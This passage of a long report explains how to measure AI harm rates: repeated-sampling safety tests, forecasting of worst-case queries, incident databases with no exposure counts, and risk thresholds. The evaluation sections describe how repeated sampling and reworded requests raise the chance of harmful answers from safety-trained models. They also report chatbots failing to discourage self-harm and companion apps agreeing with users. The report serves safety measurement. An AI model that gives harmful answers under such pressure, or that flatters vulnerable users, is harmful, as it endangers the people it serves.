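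| Prompts that failed at least once | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

The overall failure rate barely changed, because five answers to each of 5,694 prompts were already enough to estimate it well for that set of prompts. But the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Five clean answers are weak evidence about a single prompt, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% on that prompt, while 150 clean answers lower the limit to 2%.

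Testing more prompts is therefore better for estimating how often users will meet a harm, while repeating prompts is better for finding out whether a particular dangerous request ever works. Testers who can't repeat every prompt can choose the ones most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to predict hidden failures, meaning prompts that gave five clean answers but failed later. The tenth of prompts it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random choice. Repeating only those prompts saves effort but misses most hidden failures. Their failure rate also doesn't apply to the whole set, because they are riskier than average.

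#### What counts as a failure

How two models compare also depends on which of the three definitions of failure in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* is used. The table gives the expected number of failures in 100,000 similar queries, based on 9,000 answers from each model (100 per prompt).

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
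|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse under every definition, by a factor of 2.5 to 11 depending on which one is used. The definition also matters when a test finds no failures. A model with none under the widest definition has none under the narrower ones, but a model with none under a narrower definition may still have some under the widest.

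The paper also reports that the two models had nearly the same safety score with only three answers per prompt, 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS. It concludes that shallow tests hide differences that repeated sampling reveals. But under the paper's scoring rule, Gemma's 9,000 answers from repeated sampling would score about 0.88. Repetition can't explain the gap between 0.978 and 0.88, because the average failure rate on a fixed set of prompts should be about the same with three answers per prompt as with 100, as it was with five and 150 for Qwen and Gemma. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the grading.

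### Forecasting from the worst queries

The rule of three uses only whether each answer was harmful. If two queries both got harmless answers, it treats them the same, even if one had a 10% chance of a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues measure these chances directly. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a single answer to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving dangerous chemical information.

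A few queries often account for most of the risk. If 999 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and one has a 10% chance, that query accounts for 99% of the expected harm. A small test will usually miss such queries, but a large deployment will include some. Jones and colleagues therefore try to predict how bad the worst queries will be in a set much larger than the test.

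1. They measure the elicitation probability of each test query, for example 1,000 of them.
2. They take the ten highest values and note how rare each one is. The highest stands for the worst query in 1,000, the second highest for the worst two in 1,000, and so on.
3. They fit a curve to these ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, the curve is

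−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k come from the fit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect this shape for many kinds of data.

In a hypothetical example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and does so again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would therefore have a probability of 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. If the developer had collected only one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, it would probably have found no harmful answers.

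#### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast three measures of risk in much larger sets, with up to 90,000 queries for the worst-query forecasts. Their method concentrates on the ten worst test queries. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

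| Measure | Meaning | Average error | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Aggregate risk | The probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, with one answer each | 20-fold (from 1,000 queries) | 320-fold (from 1,000 queries) |

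Although the average error was 50-fold, the forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large errors must have raised the average. A developer can use such forecasts to anticipate a problem that hasn't appeared yet, but they are too rough to show that a service meets a precise target.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer who treated each forecast as an upper limit would still be wrong about one time in three.

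The three measures can also give conflicting results. Jones and colleagues found cases in which no single query was likely to produce the behaviour, but the aggregate risk was high because many small probabilities added up. A developer who looked only for high-risk queries would miss this aggregate risk.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, which a researcher can calculate from the model without generating any answers. The true risk is higher, because the model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with generated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of eliciting a harmful answer.

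The forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past traffic or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may find new uses for it. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Forecasting a day of a billion queries from 1,000 test queries would require a factor of a million. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but they didn't test this in their experiments.

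### Measuring chances too small to see

A developer who wants to forecast from the worst queries has to measure their elicitation probabilities, and doing this by repeated sampling takes a very large number of samples. Even if 10,000 answers to a query contain no harmful output, the developer can conclude from the rule of three only that the query's elicitation probability is below about 3 in 10,000.

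Angell and colleagues collected that many answers from five safety-trained models to each of their 313 harmful requests. The table compares the results with those of a test in which each model gave only its most likely answer.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
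| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama 3.1 8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. The 1.6% is closer to the relevant figure for somebody who asks once, while the 74% matters more for somebody prepared to ask thousands of times.

The number of tries also changed which model looked safer. With fewer tries, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after 1,000 tries per request the order reversed. Both rankings are valid, because a model can fail on many requests but so rarely on each that most of the failures show up only after many tries.

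#### Importance sampling

To estimate small probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. Applied to a chatbot, it works as follows:

1. Researchers take a substitute model that resembles the original but gives harmful answers much more often.
2. They collect answers from the substitute and grade each one as harmful or not.
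3. For each harmful answer, they divide the probability that the original would have given exactly that answer by the probability that the substitute would. This ratio is the answer's weight.
4. They add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the substitute gives a harmful answer half the time. In the simplest case, each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely from the original, so its weight is 1/5,000. Among 1,000 answers from the substitute, about 500 are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If the researchers had taken 1,000 answers from the original instead, they would have had a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

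Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling generally matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

Some of their estimates are far smaller, down to about five in a trillion. Their comparison with 10,000 direct answers can't confirm figures that small, because that many answers would very likely include no harmful ones whether the true rate was five in a trillion or one in a million. Importance sampling can also underestimate the rate if the substitute hardly ever produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does produce. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside auditors can't use it on most commercial models. It also depends on an automated grader, which can make mistakes.

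#### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safety training. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest rewording. The 19% is the highest of 25 estimates, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. A tester who sent the original wording 10,000 times would probably have concluded that the request was safe.

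They then checked whether estimates from some queries could predict the worst risk among others, by splitting the 7,725 reworded requests at random and using 30% to predict how likely the rest were to include a query above various levels of risk. The predictions were accurate. But a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both groups, so the model's behaviour on one group was a good guide to its behaviour on the other. Keeping all 25 wordings of each request in the same group would test whether the method also works for requests that nobody has tried in any form.

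## Can counts of AI incidents be turned into rates?

Turning a count of AI incidents into a rate requires an estimate of exposure, which nobody has measured for most kinds of AI harm. The two best-known counts come mainly from news reports, and both are rising. In mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, was number 1,828. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses software to compile its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* from news articles. The monitor grew from about 18,935 entries around 10 November to about 19,660 by 5 December, an increase of roughly 29 a day.

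The AI Incident Database is also growing faster. Its editor's *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). The database's numbering advanced by another 210 in the following three and a half months.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, separates three things that such counts mix together:

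recorded incidents = exposure × harm events per unit of exposure × share of harm events recorded

In this invented example, the count doubles although each query has become half as dangerous.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Harm events per million queries | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harm events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 4% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 |

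A reader who sees only the bottom row can't tell this case from one in which the chatbot became twice as dangerous and nothing else changed.

### What gets into a database

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) says that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share doesn't measure the rate of harm, because more stories about data-centre investments would lower it without reducing harm.

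Editors' choices also affect the count. At least 15 of the 148 entries for May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. Six of those 15 incidents happened in 2025. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country.

Entries also differ widely in scale. One recent entry covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Another covers an automated bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody. The OECD monitor also includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm, such as a forecast that AI will cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Hazards made up 37% of its entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them.

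Researchers searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two entries. One of these covered OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a company's decision to publish a statistic looked like a large increase in harm.

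### The missing denominator

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, management professor Michael Santoro (2026) calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He argues that automated driving is the one field that has largely escaped it, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Deepfakes have no agreed unit of exposure. One could count the fake videos made, the people who see them, or the occasions on which a video could do damage.

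In hiring, exposure should be measured by the number of applicants an AI system screens, because discrimination happens to applicants. No regulator counts them. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but this doesn't measure how many applicants AI screens.

Health care has better records, but one could count several things, of which Santoro gives three. The table applies them to an invented hospital where 20 patients a year are harmed in care that involved AI.

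| Unit of exposure | Number in a year | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model output, such as a risk score, whether or not anyone sees it | 2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI-assisted decision, in which a clinician responds to a recommendation | 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Patient encounter in which any AI system is active | 10,000 | 1 in 500 |

Counting model outputs covers everything the software does, but a single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, and current records rarely show which one contributed to an injury. Harmless outputs can also easily dilute the rate. If the hospital installed another tool that produced 2 million harmless scores in the background, the rate per output would halve even though the same 20 patients were harmed.

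AI-assisted decisions are closer to the point where AI affects treatment, and hospitals could count them if their record systems flagged them. This count would still miss some failures, such as an alarm for a dangerous infection that never goes off, because the clinician would have no recommendation to respond to. Patient encounters would include that case and are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but counting them gives the same weight to a visit in which AI only sorted the paperwork as to one in which it suggested the diagnosis.

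None of the three rates shows that AI caused the injuries. Showing that would require a comparison with similar patients whom doctors treated without AI. Santoro also wants hospitals to break the rates down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. The invented hospital's overall rate of 1 in 500 encounters could be the average of 1 in 200 for the quarter of encounters with uninsured patients and 1 in 1,000 for the rest.

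### A question with a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues start by writing a question with four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For example, how many hospital patients (subject) whose doctors received an AI recommendation (opportunity) got the wrong drug (risk event) in 2026 (timeframe)? The risk event is the harm event, and the timeframe is the exposure window. The subject and opportunity together define the reference class and what counts as exposure.

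They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. If an official source gives a number, they use it. Otherwise they combine partial sources, and if there are too few of those, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, they give no estimate.

Finally, they look at the direction of two trends.

| | Harm per unit of exposure is falling | Harm per unit of exposure is rising |
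|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure is falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence can't establish both directions, they call the question unclassifiable. The rule is sensible because missing data might otherwise be mistaken for an absence of harm.

Comparing two periods cancels out any constant bias in recording. If a database records one harm event in 50 in both years, its count grows at the same pace as the true number. But if it records one in 50 in the first year and one in 25 in the second, the count doubles even when harm hasn't changed.

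The labels can mislead on their own. "Mitigating" sounds reassuring, but total harm still rises if exposure grows faster than the rate falls.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example asks about US users who turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. No source counts such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built an estimate:

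1. They estimated the number of people in the US who use any chatbot in a given week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This combined ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the US.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these people, OpenAI's weekly figure for ChatGPT, have a relevant conversation each week.
3. They took the share of undesired responses from OpenAI's tests: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
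4. They multiplied these numbers for each month and added up the months.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Undesired conversations (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Undesired share | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

Harm rose while harm per conversation fell, so they classified the trend as mitigating. To allow for errors, they assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their program then gave 59% to mitigating, 32% to unclassifiable and 10% to escalating.

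Those percentages are calculated as if errors in harm and exposure were independent, but the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the undesired share. If the true number of users was 50% higher in both years, both estimates would rise by 50% and their ratio would stay the same. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results.

OpenAI's tests used difficult conversations, so 60% is probably far too high for ordinary ones, which makes the totals much less reliable than the trend. If the true shares were a tenth as large in both years, there would have been 240,000 undesired conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, but the rate would still have fallen by 44%. The trend would be wrong only if ordinary conversations improved by a different proportion from difficult ones, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

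#### Do ChatGPT's figures hold for other chatbots?

The boldest assumption is that every chatbot failed as often as ChatGPT and improved on the same dates. ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to 60% during these two years, so the assumption applied to a growing share of conversations with other companies' products.

If other chatbots handled 35% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and didn't improve at all, the overall undesired share would be 0.65 × 33% + 0.35 × 60%, or about 43%, and there would be 5.1 million undesired conversations instead of 4 million. The rate would still have fallen from 60%, so the classification would not change.

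It could fail if other chatbots were already worse and came to attract a much larger share of people in distress. If they failed 90% of the time in both years, and their share of relevant conversations grew from 20% to 60%, the overall rate would rise from 66% to 67% despite ChatGPT's improvement. Such rapid growth seems unlikely for the market as a whole, but it is harder to rule out for teenagers, because many of them use companion apps such as Character.AI, which tend to agree with users instead of challenging them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and companion apps separately, which would be more informative than refining the average.

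#### One year or one month

Whether harm rose also depends on the exposure window. Under the same assumptions, there were about 135,000 undesired conversations in January 2024 and 130,000 in December 2025. In between, the number climbed to roughly 600,000 a month by July 2025, then dropped sharply when the assumed failure rate did. Comparing whole years shows harm rising by two-thirds, but comparing the first and last months shows almost no change. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

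### Automated cars

Automated driving has better data on both harm and exposure. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 incidents with injury or property damage in NHTSA's crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that automated vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, 3.3 times as many. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, and they assigned a 91% probability to the trend being "mitigating".

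The mileage for 2025 is less reliable than it looks, so Santoro is too optimistic about this field. It was calculated by dividing Waymo's total by its assumed share of all automated miles, the average of 49% and 68%. The 49% is a share of miles, but the 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, which would equal its share of miles only if its cars crashed as often per mile as everybody else's. Using 49% alone gives a rate of about 4.4 for 2025, and using 68% gives about 7.5. Both are lower than 9.4, so the rate fell either way, but the fall could be anything from 21% to 54%.

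*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from disease surveillance to study automated cars in California. Health agencies have long had to interpret case counts that rise when doctors test more people. Abraham and colleagues likewise try to correct incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention. They then place each type of incident in one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare cases that safeguards keep under control.

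California requires companies that test automated cars to report their collisions and mileage, so the news-based counts could be checked against official ones. The monthly correlation between the AI Incident Database and the official collision reports was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two sources' phases matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance.

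From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of news-based incidents was nearly flat. The rate per million miles driven fell by 0.023 incidents each month, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, chance alone would have produced a trend at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues think the result suggests that more driving, not greater danger, explains the incidents. They may be right, but the data are also compatible with a slightly rising rate. Dividing by miles corrects only for exposure, and the share of crashes that reach the news may also have changed.

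They conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. In their demonstration, they used the incident reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded or stopped. These dates show when there was more driving, and so more chances for an incident, but as they concede, they don't show whether each mile became more dangerous.

### Why deliberate misuse is harder

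Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake investment scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. Car companies can log every mile, but criminals don't report their attempts, and targets often don't notice the ones that fail.

Cyberattack data show how missing incidents can distort a rate. Verizon, a telecoms company, publishes yearly figures on security incidents. In its 2026 report, 34% of incidents at financial firms of all sizes were confirmed data breaches, compared with about 96% at those with at least 1,000 employees. The gap is more likely to come from reporting than from large banks being that easy to break into. They probably deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only after a breach, so most of the failed attacks never enter the data.

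For scams, even the number of victims is uncertain. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but a victim may not know that a video was fake. Older surveys suggest only about 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation.

The obvious substitute for the number of attempts is the number of people scammers could reach, about 249 million US adults who use the internet. That number hardly changed, so complaints per person rose by about half. But if scammers made three times as many attempts, complaints per attempt fell by half. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts probably grew faster than losses, but they had too little evidence to classify the trend.

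Attackers also choose their targets. If one bank improves its defences, criminals may move to another, so the first bank's rate falls while the total number of thefts stays the same. Accidents don't work this way, since making one car safer doesn't make other cars crash more often.

A rate per attempt could be misleading even with perfect records. Suppose AI lets a gang send ten times as many scam messages, and twice as many people lose money. The number of victims per message falls by 80%, which would count as "mitigating" under the framework, although the average resident's risk has doubled. The share of residents who lose money in a year is a better measure of public risk. Researchers could estimate it by surveying a random sample of residents about their losses, without knowing how many messages the gang sent.

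## How should the risk of a rare, severe harm be stated over time?

Surveys and incident databases can't measure the rate of a disaster that has never happened, but companies and regulators still have to decide how much risk of one to accept. The aviation, nuclear and car industries have long set limits on failures too rare to count.

| Industry | Harm event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
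| Nuclear power (US) | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Nuclear power (US) | A large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Cars | A dangerous random hardware failure, at the strictest safety level | 1 in 100 million per hour of operation |

The aviation limit is ten times as strict per hour as the one for cars. But for an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and a car driven 300 hours a year, both limits allow one failure in about 333,000 years.

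### How other industries set their limits

The aviation limit comes from 1988 guidance by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* covers how to calculate the average probability per flight-hour. Averaging matters because some failures are dangerous only at certain moments. Suppose an aircraft's landing gear fails dangerously in one landing in 200 million. On two-hour flights, this is 2.5 failures per billion flight-hours, which is over the limit. On ten-hour flights, it is 0.5, which is within the limit, although each landing is just as risky.

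The limit applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the target for all systems together as less than one accident per 10 million hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, says the European term for such failures, "extremely improbable", means that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. If a type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, the expected number of failures at the limit is 0.06 for one kind and 6 for all 100 kinds together.

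*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a 2025 proposal for AI developers, restates the aviation limit as one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years. This figure is based on 8,760 flight-hours a year, so it is correct only for a plane that flies continuously.

The nuclear limits apply to events that may not hurt anybody. In a policy paper, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, gives one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a subsidiary goal for core damage. A country with 100 reactors at this limit would expect one core-damage event per century. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, gives the stricter objective for large early releases. It finds that a reactor that only just met both objectives would still pose significantly less risk to public health than the NRC's health goals allow.

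ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, limits dangerous hardware failures in cars to one per 100 million hours. If 250 million cars each run for 300 hours a year, they run for 75 billion hours in total, so the limit allows about 750 of these failures a year.

The figure of 750 is the most failures that one limit allows, not a forecast of failures or deaths. A manufacturer can do better than the limit, and a failure might not kill anyone. A car might brake without warning on an empty road, or its driver might regain control. The limit also applies separately to each safety goal, such as preventing unintended braking. If every car had ten goals at this level, the limits would allow 7,500 failures. The limits don't cover software faults or drivers' mistakes.

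### One model, one developer or all developers

Hours of operation would be a poor unit for the most severe AI risks, because a model can run on thousands of computers at once and a single user might do all the damage. Koessler and colleagues argue that much of the risk could come from a few decisions, such as whether to release a model. They suggest a 12-month period because it fits the yearly business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A one-year limit could miss an attack that somebody began planning with a model's help in the first year and carried out in the third.

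A shorter period needs a lower limit on the probability of harm. Allowing 1% over five years is about the same as allowing 0.2% a year, so a company that kept the 1% limit but shortened the period to one year would accept about five times the risk.

The number of models and developers matters as much. Suppose that five developers each release four models a year, each model is in use for one year, and catastrophes are independent. The total risk that a 1% limit allows then depends heavily on what the limit covers.

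| What the 1% limit covers | Chance of a catastrophe in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All developers together, each year | 1% | 9.6% |
| Each developer, each year | 4.9% | 39% |
| Each model, over its lifetime | 18% | 87% |

To keep the industry's total risk near 1% a year, each of the five developers could carry an annual risk of only 0.2%, and each model 0.05%. If the developers' models shared a flaw, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be lower than the table shows, but several companies' systems might fail at once.

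A limit on risk over a model's lifetime counts harm that takes years to appear. However, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't withdraw every copy, so the model's lifetime has no clear end. A yearly limit at least lets a regulator ask for a new estimate when people find new uses for the model.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* treats risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI. Its example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance "that an LLM enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure", but this can also be read as a limit for each large language model. If five models were each at that limit, their combined chance would be 41% a year.

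*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, "not just one". One response is to limit only the risk that a new model adds. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, but warn that somebody has to decide whether to include competitors' models in the baseline. If five equally dangerous models are available, each developer can argue that withdrawing its own would change little. Each model could then pass a test of added risk even if the five together posed an unacceptable risk.

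### Proposed limits for AI

Most AI companies' safety policies use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as helping a beginner make a weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

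They also want the limit to match the range of dangers it covers. US rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the earlier total of 90. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends stricter limits when they cover fewer scenarios or a shorter period.

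Companies have been slow to adopt such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework referred only to "severe harm" and did not define the term.

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for all companies, based on expected harm per year. For each type of attack,

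expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so AI adds $125 million a year. To account for how the developer releases the model, Anterola and colleagues multiply harm by a factor that is 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for published weights.

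The method is easier to check than a vague description of a capability, but its inputs are weak. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber parameters as illustrative, and even the current cost of cybercrime is uncertain. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

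Expected harm also doesn't show how severe a single event could be. A thousand attacks a year that cost $1 million each and a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster both have an expected cost of $1 billion a year. Insurers could plan for the attacks, but the disaster might bankrupt them. A limit for rare disasters therefore also needs to state the probability of exceeding a given level of harm in a year.

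### What 272 experts estimated for 2025 to 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place from September to November 2025, and the exposure window ran to September 2030.

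For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments added no new AI-specific protections, and once assuming that those organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

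| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, no new protections | Catastrophe within five years, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if no new protections were added, and at least 5% for every risk even with pragmatic efforts.

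The percentages can't simply be combined, because many of the risks overlap. An AI-designed weapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Eighteen risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from the number of risks.

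The definition of catastrophe also covers events as different in severity as a $100 billion loss and a global collapse of democracy. The published scale doesn't specify whether the loss must come from one event or can build up over five years. If it can build up, an extra $20 billion of AI-enabled fraud a year would meet the threshold. A reader who takes 21.5% to be the chance of a million deaths is therefore probably overestimating that chance.

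Forecasters in an earlier tournament estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but the tournament's definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk, not forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. They describe their survey's figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

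### Estimates of extinction

*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported a public exchange in September 2026 in which three Anthropic researchers gave different time horizons. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or a similarly bad outcome could happen "in the next few years".

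The first two phrases are easy to confuse, and Axios summarised the warnings as being about "this decade". Hubinger's window runs to about September 2036. If his 10% applied to a window ending at the end of 2030 instead, the average yearly risk would more than double.

Older surveys show how much a question's wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers each received one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

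| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause it? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a limit of 100 years barely changed the answers, and the small fall in the mean could be chance. Respondents may have expected any such disaster to happen within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the horizon. The third question had a higher mean than the first, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered each question, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but the gap in the means is unlikely to be due to chance. Describing a particular route to disaster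 may have made it easier to imagine.

The answer format can matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw example odds for unlikely events.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the first question from the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years after the researchers, and picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

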